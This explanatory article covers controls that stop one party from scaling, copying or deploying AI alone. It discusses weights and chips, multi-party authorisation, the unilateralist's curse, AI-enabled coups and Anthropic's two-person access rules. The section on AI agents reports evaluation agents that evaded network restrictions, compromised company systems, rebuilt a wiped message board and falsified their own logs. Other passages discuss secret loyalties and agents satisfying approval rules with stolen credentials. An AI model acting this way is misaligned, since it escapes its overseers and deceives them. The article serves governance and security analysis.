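# Controls that prevent any single party from scaling, copying or deploying AI systems alone

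## What it means for one party to act alone on an AI system

Controls on unilateral action in artificial intelligence are technical and institutional arrangements that require others to agree before one person, company or government can train a larger AI system, copy or deploy a system, or change who may use it. Some are ordinary, such as a second signature inside a company. Others have been proposed but not built, such as chips that will not run a large computation until several parties have signed for it.

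The subject matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because few organisations build them. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that no one should dominate through AI, and the heads of the largest laboratories said that none of them could slow down alone. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laboratories' statements and found that none had described who outside the company can stop anything.

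A party acts alone when no other party's refusal would stop it, even if other people take part. Whether a party can act alone depends on the party and the act.

### Weights, training and chips

A current AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. In training, developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them, over an enormous number of rounds. The result is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a full copy of that file and enough chips can run the model.

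The chips do many calculations at once, and companies house thousands of them together in data centres. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running one copy of a finished model (inference) costs far less than training it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, although a service with many users needs thousands. So a group that cannot afford to train a frontier model may still be able to run a stolen one.

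The British defence and security institute RUSI (2026) calls a model a system once someone adds a user interface, safety filters and a setting for its use. It also distinguishes closed models, which people can reach only through an interface the developer controls, from open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Chips and weights need different kinds of control. A chip is a physical object, so two parties cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever has the chip can unplug it. Weights are information, and Sastry and colleagues stress how hard it is to keep people from accessing information once it has spread.

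### The four acts

Scaling can mean doing a larger training run, which produces a more capable model, or running many more copies of an existing model, which get more work done. A large training run is hard to hide completely, because the biggest sites draw as much power as small cities. *AI data centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, tracks their construction through satellite images and permits. In mid-2026, Epoch AI put the largest known site at the equivalent of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. By November, the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

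But outsiders can see a data centre without knowing whether it is being used for a training run. Sastry and colleagues point out that most data centres also host other work, and that only the owner can report what the machines are doing. Running more copies of a system is even harder to detect from outside, since an operator with spare chips only has to assign them to the new copies.

Copying a model requires access to its files and somewhere to put them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under half an hour. The owner may not notice, because the original stays where it was. No one can recall the copy, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about models that developers release on purpose, and it applies at least as well to leaked ones. The copy would also be hard to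 find, because a thief needs only a few dozen AI chips to run it, and Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 million worldwide in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.

Deploying means making a system available, either to a company's own staff or to customers and the public. Internal use is less visible than a public launch, and Sastry and colleagues argue that it may be more dangerous, because a model running inside the company may find it easier to reach private code and even its own weights. An operator that still holds every copy can stop a deployment but cannot undo what the system has already done. If a model has designed a pathogen and someone has shared the design, the design remains available after the operator switches off the model.

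Changing access terms means altering who may use a model, for what, at what price and until when. With a hosted model, this requires only authority over an account setting or a contract, and no equipment. Often only the users notice the change. Once a model's weights are open, control over access passes to the users who run it, as OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains, and the developer can change far less.

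| Act | What it requires | What outsiders see | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | Tens of thousands of chips or more, for weeks or months | The site and its power supply, seldom the run | The operator can halt it; finished weights last until someone deletes every copy |
| More running copies | Weights and spare chips | Very little | The operator can shut them down |
| Copying the weights | Access to the files, storage | Often nothing | No, once a copy is out of the owner's reach |
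| Deployment | Weights, chips, surrounding software | Public launches, rarely internal use | The operator can stop it, but its effects remain |
| New access terms | Authority over the service | A change for the users it affects | Yes, apart from losses in the interval |

Copying differs from scaling and deployment because it is irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand. A leak also weakens the other controls, because the new holder can deploy the model, run as many copies as its chips allow and set its own terms without asking the developer. Only a very large training run would still require a very large number of chips.

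### The parties who might act

An employee with access to a model's weights could copy them, and one with access to the cluster could start a job. The standard defences are aimed at such employees. The security controls listed by RAND, an American research organisation, include encrypting the weights and limiting access to authorised staff according to their roles. A company can also require a second employee to approve any transfer, so that an engineer acting in secret would need an accomplice.

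A chief executive who can replace both approvers can in effect act alone, even under a two-person rule. The executive can keep replacing them until two people say yes, and may never need to, since the approvers know the executive controls their careers. Binding the executive requires an approver whom the executive cannot dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal on such a person, who could stop training runs above a set size.

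If the required approver is a director of the company, the company can still act alone. Its board, managers and staff may all agree to something the rest of the world would reject, and only a requirement for outside approval constrains them as a group.

An agreement with the developer may leave out the cloud provider. Satariano and colleagues report that Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company in that position can act alone to cut off a customer's access to chips. Some of its staff may also have physical access to machines that hold a customer's model weights, and a rule limited to the developer's employees would not cover them.

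Governments can give orders to companies within their borders, and some can steal model weights from abroad. National law is a weak check on a government that can rewrite it, so a binding refusal has to come from a party the government does not control, such as an independent court or another state that holds part of what is needed to scale, copy or deploy the system.

An AI agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a browser and a computer account, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent that also holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open other systems, could itself be the party that acts alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an authorised agent as one that acts under a mandate from a person or organisation. An agent that can create other agents should generally pass on only part of its own permissions,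 because otherwise it could scale itself.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, between May and July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. After OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. None of this amounts to an agent training its own successor, but it shows the need to check whether software could satisfy rules written for staff. An agent that gets hold of two employees' credentials, for example, can satisfy a two-person rule with no person involved.

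### What counts as multi-party authorisation

Multi-party authorisation is a rule, enforced by people or machines, that an action goes ahead only if several separate parties, called keyholders, approve it. The online reference doc.surf compares the rule to a weapon that two people must unlock with different keys, and stresses that it prevents the act instead of dealing with the damage afterwards. The definition leaves open how many keyholders must agree. Keyholders are not separate if one of them can appoint, dismiss or impersonate the others.

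Logging records who did what, which helps an investigator and may deter an employee, but it does not block the act. A copy can take half an hour, and people may not recognise unauthorised activity until much later. In the OpenAI incident, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Meanwhile, the agents had falsified their own activity logs.

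Advice differs from authorisation in that the act can still happen if the adviser says no and everyone else carries on. Independent evaluators of frontier models, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Voluntary audits and model cards, which describe a model and how its developer trained it, also only supply information. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that the decisive question is whether a given system may operate in a given place for a given purpose.

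A licence from one regulator is harder to classify. A company that needs one cannot lawfully go ahead alone, but whoever persuades, captures or commands the regulator has the only approval required. Sastry and colleagues suggest that several parties could share what they call the "start switch" of a large training run, or that one governing third party could hold it. If the switch were shared, chips would process a job only once every party had signed it cryptographically. They regard the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases.

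They also raise the most serious objection to sharing the switch. Sharing it makes it harder for one actor to go ahead, but it also lets every party with a veto block something useful. This risk is real, and it is greater under a unanimity rule than with a single regulator, because any one of five keyholders could refuse. Requiring only some of the keyholders to agree reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

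Much of the necessary engineering also hasn't been done. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists preventing model theft, enforcing limits on computing and governing models jointly among the field's unsolved problems.

### An order to train overnight

Suppose a chief executive tells staff one evening to start the company's largest training run ever before the board wakes up. Dozens of engineers may take part, but the executive is still acting alone if any engineer who refuses is replaced and the run goes ahead, because no single engineer can stop it. If all the engineers refused together, they would have a veto of sorts, but it would be informal and would weaken as AI agents take over the work of running training jobs.

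The order can only cover chips that the company already owns or rents, because even the fastest large sites take many months to build. It would also take weeks to carry out. Epoch AI put the largest training run known in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A site with 700,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that, would perform about 10²⁵ operations in ten hours, or 2 per cent of such a run, and would need about three weeks to finish it. Actual runs often last longer, and Epoch AI estimates that they can make economic sense for up to about nine months. A board that learned of the order at breakfast could therefore still prevent nearly all of the run, if it had the power to stop it, whereas a copy of the weights ordered at the same time would have been finished before midnight.

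The board could use a log to see what happened. A safety team could object, but the executive could proceed anyway. Two-person approval would delay the executive by some hours and perhaps lead to a resignation or a leak to the press, which has some value but would not stop the run. A licensing law would make the run illegal without a permit, but the run would still be possible unless the chips or the cloud provider enforced the law. Multi-party authorisation would prevent the run if the executive had no power over the keyholders and the machines would not start without them.

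Even then, the rule has to cover continuing a run as well as starting one. If it covers only the start of runs above a certain size, the executive can start a smaller one without approval and let it keep going.

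## Why require several approvals, and how many

A chief executive who orders a training run may be trying to seize power, or may wrongly believe that the run is a good idea. Requiring other people's approval can guard against both. The approvers can catch a mistake only if they judge well and separately from one another, and they can stop an abuse only if the executive cannot pressure or replace them.

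### Well-meaning people who misjudge

Suppose several parties could each release a dangerous model, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates whether the release would do more good than harm, and any estimate may be wrong. If the release would in fact be harmful, most of them will probably hold back. But the model will be released if even one party is too optimistic, and a larger group is more likely to include such a party. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

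If each of n parties independently mistakes a harmful act for a beneficial one with probability p, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the paper's main example, each party's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An act with a true value of −1 then looks beneficial to any one party about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that someone acts is about 50 per cent with four parties and 82 per cent with ten.

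No one in this model is selfish, and the parties underestimate as often as they overestimate, but the highest estimate determines the outcome. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

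Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each party should lower its willingness to act alone until the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. The parties could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. But they may not know who the other parties are, the evidence may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

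A party can also correct its own estimate. A careful bidder at an auction considers what the item is worth if hers is the highest bid, and offers less. Likewise, a developer can estimate the value of a release assuming everyone else has judged it harmful. In a version of the model where acts are as likely to be good as bad, a lone party should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two parties, the best threshold for each is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

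Few people can do this calculation in practice, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deference. Under deference, each party keeps its own opinion but lets a law, a convention or a vote decide what happens. Even letting the tallest party decide would remove the group's bias towards action, but it would not help if that party had poor judgement. In the paper's five-party calculations, a majority vote does almost as well as parties who know the true value.

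An approval threshold imposes the same deference on people who might not defer voluntarily, but it doesn't settle who should vote. As the authors point out, a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the act was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to do it. A vote among frontier developers would have this problem, because the people most worried about building such models may have chosen not to build them. It would also leave out nearly everyone the decision affects.

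### Does the curse apply to AI?

The problem grows with the number of parties that can act. Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, but many could run a stolen one. Requiring several approvals inside each company can reduce the problem but not remove it, since the most optimistic company can still go ahead. Suppose four companies each depend on one executive who wrongly approves a harmful release 10 per cent of the time. At least one company will then go ahead with the release 34 per cent of the time. If each company instead needs three approvals out of five from people who err equally often, the figure falls to 3.4 per cent. Both figures assume that all the errors are independent.

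Developers' errors may well not be independent, because developers read much of the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If they all erred together, four companies would be no more likely to release a harmful model than one, and the formula would overstate the danger. But a majority vote would then be wrong as often as any single company.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, objects that people mistake the curse for a flaw in collective action, whoever the agents are. Bostrom and colleagues' result supports this objection, because parties who raise their thresholds for acting avoid much of the loss. But to do this, a company would have to know roughly how many others could act, and then raise its threshold against its own commercial interest. Requiring an outside party's approval doesn't rely on the company to restrain itself in this way.

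Existing institutions may catch many of the mistakes. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Entrepreneurs are also useful to society partly because they try things that most people think worthless. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three. His argument therefore supports requiring approvals only for acts that no later check could put right, and not for ordinary research.

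History also includes many people who defied the majority and turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same clearance presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have backed Ellsberg. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. None of this shows that the bias is harmless now, but the Ellsberg case is a good reason to exempt whistleblowing from any approval rule. An employee can report a dangerous training run without starting one or copying the weights.

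### Leaders who abuse their control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue from the risk of abuse in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, similarly notes that coups have traditionally needed many conspirators. It also describes a slower route to power that nobody has to plan, in which a government comes to depend on one company's systems for critical operations.

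A leader who now needs other people's cooperation could do without it if AI systems replaced those people and obeyed only the leader. Forethought expects the public and the armed forces to push for such systems to obey the law first. But it points out that a head of state has real legal authority over the military, that it can be unclear which should prevail when laws and orders conflict, and that a war could lead to rushed deployment. A robot army trained to follow both the law and the president, with no instruction on which comes first, might follow an illegal order.

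A system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Whoever controls training could plant one, and each generation of models could pass it on to the next. But an executive who tried this would have to trust the AI not to have goals of its own. Davidson said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that an automated military would probably run hundreds of specialised systems, not copies of one model. He said it might be very hard to make them all loyal to the same person without contractors or military reviewers noticing.

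The report's remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies will probably withhold models that can design weapons or break into networks, with good reason, but executives and officials could demand access for themselves. If AI research speeds up, even a few months' head start could matter a lot. In *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar acknowledges that the speed-up may be too weak to give any developer a lasting lead. Voters, courts and journalists may also defend the power they have. Giving more people access is a possible remedy, but wide access to weapons design would also be dangerous.

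These risks reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the head of a single national AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He uses them to build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, which the military then buys. No outside organisation can detect the loyalties, because none has AI as capable as his.

Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He assumed that a couple of steps had perhaps a 40 per cent chance each, then wondered whether he should raise the estimate because both a company and a head of state might try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more sceptical of arguments from concentrated power. It holds that such power does not by itself amount to catastrophe, and that anyone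 predicting one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Forethought answers that demand by pointing to the loss of human cooperation. This answer is reasonable for a military that has automated most of its force, but much weaker where thousands of people still have to carry out the orders. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing a democracy, however, would justify requiring several approvals for a few very large decisions, despite some delay.

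Someone powerful enough to stage a coup may be able to remove the controls first. The authors accept this, but think some controls would survive because removing them would hurt other powerful people. They also expect that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems plausible for an executive who drifts into exclusive control, but less so for a determined head of state. Either way, changing the rule or the keyholders should require at least as many approvals as the training run.

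The report recommends shared approval for several uses of AI. Access to models without safeguards could require permission from more than one party, and AI research projects that use a lot of computing power could need more sign-offs than small ones. Large groups of autonomous weapons could be required to act only on orders that several people have approved, with a court able to veto unlawful ones. The report does not specify how many people should have to approve these orders.

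### Five keyholders

To see how many approvals to require, suppose that five keyholders consider a proposal and each misjudges it 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A harmful proposal goes ahead if enough of them wrongly approve it, and a useful one fails if too many wrongly refuse it. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance that a boss who wants a harmful proposal approved sways all five keyholders.

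| Approvals needed | Harmful act goes ahead | Useful act blocked | Harmful act goes ahead, with the boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% | 12.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Suppose five keyholders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging an act. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that a harmful act goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If three must approve, a harmful act goes ahead only if at least three of them make a mistake, and the chance of that is 0.86 per cent. Blocking a useful act also takes at least three mistakes, so that risk is the same. Requiring all five to approve almost eliminates wrongful approval, but it blocks 41 per cent of useful acts, because one mistaken refusal is enough.

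Whether to require a fourth approval depends on how bad a wrongful approval is compared with a wrongful refusal. If harmful and useful proposals are equally common, moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes sense only if a wrongful approval is more than nine times as bad. Moving from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5 makes sense only if it is more than 729 times as bad. If useful proposals are ten times as common as harmful ones, these figures become 90 and 7,290. Sending a frontier model's weights outside the company might well justify a fourth approval, since no one can undo it, but most research jobs would not.

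### Mistakes that keyholders share

When the boss may sway the keyholders, the chance of wrongful approval under 3-of-5 rises from 0.86 to 5.8 per cent. Requiring unanimity lowers it only to 5 per cent, and using nine keyholders with a threshold of five lowers it only to 5.1 per cent. Keeping 3-of-5 but halving the boss's chance of swaying the keyholders would lower it to 3.3 per cent.

The usual mathematical case for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a study of how opinion leaders affect this result, warns that correlated errors can erode or even reverse the majority's advantage. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the exact limit for voters who share a common influence. However large the group, the chance of a wrong majority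 cannot fall below the chance that the influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that is the 5 per cent chance that the boss succeeds.

The same paper gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is equivalent to, based on how much its vote share varies. If any two voters' errors have a correlation of γ, then n voters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten. Because of the boss, the five keyholders' errors have a correlation of about 0.31, so they are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters.

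A shared influence can also be a document or an AI system. If all five keyholders rely on the developer's own safety report, one omission can mislead them all. They may also consult the same AI adviser, and 80,000 Hours warns that such advisers could be subtly biased towards the companies that built them. Davidson suggests that two laboratories could train systems separately and have them check each other for secret loyalties. This works only if the two systems have not copied the same flaw or agreed to cooperate.

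Independence is easier to protect if no one can influence enough keyholders to meet the threshold. Suppose the boss can sway only two of the five, again with a 5 per cent chance of success. Even if the boss succeeds, at least one of the other three would have to approve by mistake, so the chance of wrongful approval under 3-of-5 drops to 2.2 per cent. Neither a company nor a government should therefore appoint three of the five. A deliberate abuser is also likely to approach the weakest keyholders, so the average error rate is a poor guide to the danger.

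### Vetoes that block useful work

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of the curse, in which any one party can block an act that would benefit everyone. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays there. As with the curse, the risk grows with the number of parties. If ten keyholders must all approve, and each independently rejects 10 per cent of useful proposals by mistake, together they block about 65 per cent of them.

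Sastry and colleagues, who raise this objection to a shared start switch, add that each veto would give its holder great power over technical progress. They cite the political scientist Francis Fukuyama on how vetoes can block even the goals their supporters wanted to advance. In *Overcoming Vetocracy*, a lecture on climate policy, Fukuyama (2023) uses "vetocracy" for what results when the many checks in American government combine with political polarisation. In Persuasion's *An Abundance Reading List*, he gives the example of power lines, which take nearly ten years to complete in the United States, delaying the move to clean energy. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* (Rinehart, 2024) blames vetocracy for delays to homes, nuclear plants, hospital beds and wildfire management.

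Refusing to approve an AI system can also lead to deaths. The blocked system might have found a flaw in a hospital's software before criminals did, or helped develop a vaccine. Keyholders may still refuse too often, because people will blame them for approving a system that causes a disaster but rarely for blocking one that would have done good. A keyholder can also trade its consent for something unrelated. And if rivals face no such rule, vetoing a careful developer's system may help a careless developer overtake it.

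A party with the power to refuse can use it to gain control. 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Forethought considers training AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, and warns that the committee could then stage a coup. People can ignore an absurd ruling from a court, but AI systems trained this way might obey one from the committee.

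Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a related worry about AI that always follows the law. He said that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and that countries may sometimes need people to break the rules. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much. This is a reason not to give keyholders permanent powers with no legal way to replace them. It is a weak reason to let one executive release a model, since that decision may be just as hard to reverse.

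### Ways to limit the veto

If approval doesn't have to be unanimous, no single keyholder can block a proposal. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a proposal fails only if at least three keyholders refuse. But the rule works badly if keyholders vote in blocs instead of judging separately. If two always side with the developer and two with a regulator, the fifth decides every disputed case and is the obvious person to bribe. A majority can also impose a risk on a minority that would suffer most of the harm.

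Time limits prevent a keyholder from blocking an action by never answering. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. An AI rule could likewise make a refusal expire unless enough keyholders renewed it.

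A time limit on keyholders' decisions achieves little if silence counts as refusal, but if silence counts as approval, a developer can submit hundreds of requests just before a holiday. Sastry and colleagues note that keyholders need details of a training run that the developer may regard as secret. A developer could also withhold those details and wait, so the time limit should start only once the keyholders have the information they need. Even then, the limit fails if testing a system takes longer than it allows.

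Emergency powers let fewer people approve an action when waiting would be dangerous, such as deploying a system to stop an ongoing cyberattack. They are also an obvious way to get around the requirement for several approvals. Forethought warns that scrutiny weakens in a crisis and that leaders might deploy loyal AI systems under emergency powers. Someone other than the person who wants to act should therefore declare the emergency, and the permission should expire within days. It should not cover irreversible acts such as copying weights to a new holder. These limits will sometimes be too strict for a real emergency. They also fail if the same leader controls both the declaration and the body that reviews it.

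Stopping can require fewer approvals than starting. Forethought proposes remote off-switches for autonomous weapons, with the switches controlled by humans and not dependent on the AI's own judgement. In Davidson's version, one company's system operates a robot and another company's system can shut it down. For a training run, any one of five keyholders might be able to order a pause, while continuing or restarting the run would need three approvals.

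Letting any one keyholder pause a run brings back the spoiler's problem, since at least one of the five would wrongly stop a useful run 41 per cent of the time. If the pause lasts only until all five can vote, at least three of them must be wrong for a mistaken pause to continue, which happens 0.86 per cent of the time. One stubborn keyholder could still order repeated pauses, so each should have a limited number.

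Making a system easy to stop is a poor rule where the interruption itself does harm, as it might for a system that runs a hospital or defends a network. An attacker who took over the off switch could then shut the system down at the worst moment. A pause also does not help once someone has copied the weights.

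## Two-person approval inside an AI company

A company cannot take back a copied model, so if it wants to stop employees acting alone, it has good reason to start with access to the weights. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic recommended a two-person rule to all frontier developers. Under Anthropic's design, no employee has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Large technology companies already used this rule against skilled attackers and disloyal staff, and Anthropic argued that small labs could adopt it too.

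### A request to read the weights

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic has to open a model's weight files because one cluster is producing garbled answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main steps she would follow, and the company's February 2026 risk report covers some additional technical checks.

The engineer starts without access. She has to log in from a company-managed laptop, because no other device can authenticate to systems containing model weights. She also needs a physical security key, a small piece of hardware that responds only to the company's real login page. She then writes a justification, and a second employee must approve the request when she makes it, even if she received general permission months earlier.

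Software enforces limits that the approver could not easily check. Anthropic says its systems reject attempts from outside approved network locations to perform operations on sensitive resources, even when the credentials are valid. It says they also prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

Access then expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic doesn't say how long that period is, but anyone using a privileged cloud account must log in again every hour. A central system logs security events and raises an alert when it detects suspicious activity. A useful log of this request would record the engineer, her reason, the approver, the device, and when access began and ended.

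The second employee approves the engineer's access but not each action she takes with it. Until the access expires, she works alone within the limits of her permissions and the other controls. A stricter rule would require a separate approval before anyone moved the files.

The rule slows work somewhat. If the garbled answers begin at three in the morning, the engineer needs a colleague to approve her work at that hour, so the company has to keep approvers on call. But if many colleagues can approve her work, one stubborn approver cannot block it for long.

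A greater risk is that approvers stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often asks an employee to approve a command before running it. Anthropic reports that users have become less cautious in these reviews, probably because almost none turn up anything malicious. Someone who approves thirty legitimate requests for weights every day may well become careless too.

One remedy is to make such requests rare. Anthropic's public record of its policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a security plan from October 2024 to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. If such a tool could find the fault in the cluster, the engineer would not need to open the files.

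### Controls that support the second approval

Separation of duties means that the person who requests or prepares an action cannot also approve it. This has to apply to changes to the approval software too, because an engineer who can change that software alone could bypass her colleague's approval.

Companies use code review, in which someone other than the author checks a change before it takes effect. For code that protects the weights, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and assigns the most important files to a specific team. Each change also carries a cryptographic signature. In February 2026, the company said that people reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. Those codebases held most of the important code for developing models and running infrastructure, but only some of the research code.

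An allowlist names the programs that may run on a device and blocks all others. This stops malware from running however it reached the device, although Anthropic claims this protection only against less sophisticated malware. Adding programs to the list also needs an approval process, because an employee who can add any program on their own can run any program.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the copying of a model's weights because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending out a full copy takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

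A slow connection gives the security team time to notice unusual traffic and block it, though it does not stop a theft by itself. A team could easily miss a two-hour transfer on a Sunday but would have much longer to catch one that took 93 days. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish before someone noticed.

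Machines that serve customers cannot easily work under very low limits on outgoing data. A service that sends out a million tokens (words or parts of words) every second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second, which is enough to carry 1 terabyte in about 2.9 days. A limit of 1 megabit per second might suit a store of finished weights, but the service could not run under it.

Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted this was feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its safety roadmap, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much this isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

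### What Anthropic promises, and against whom

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against misuse and theft, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. In its announcement, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including the preliminary data limits and two-person authorisation for access to model weights.

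These protections are meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and what Anthropic calls basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically target the company. Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders its policy had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

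Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The engineer in the example meets this definition because she can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not promise that its controls would stop her from stealing the weights, even though she needs a colleague's approval. The two-person rule protects more clearly against an outsider who takes over her account, since the outsider would still need the second employee's approval.

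The exclusion remained in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the document of that name, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic listed two-person approval among ten main controls for weights, but it redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-person rule has known weaknesses.

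Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends much stronger controls for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. At that point, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require limits on everyone, including the chief executive.

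Anthropic says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations alone, because a careful developer might fall behind careless ones. This may be a good reason not to pause research alone, but it is a weaker reason not to restrict the chief executive's access to weights, because that restriction would slow the company far less. The matter is fairly urgent, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate such research as soon as early 2027.

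In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that the rewritten policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. The two-person rule is less open to this criticism because an auditor could test whether one employee's request fails without a second approval.

### The dispute over cloud providers

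Claude's weights are also on machines in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have an interest in competing models. In late 2025 a critic argued online that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the theft of the weights, the critic argued, the company's own team could reach the machines, and ordinary data-centre hardware would not withstand skilled attackers with physical access.

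The critic estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. The critic complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, but did not think the company was being especially reckless.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud environment. Another Anthropic employee said that the policy treated people with access at a cloud provider as insiders and therefore excluded the critic's scenario. The critic answered that few readers would take "insiders" to include executives at a rival company.

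The second staff member explained that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights. On this reading, Anthropic promises protection against cloud staff who can reach only the machines, and the staff member believed that Anthropic was well protected against them. But the written definition refers to access to systems that process weights, which could cover far more people. The staff member did not know why it was written that way, and offered to push for clearer wording.

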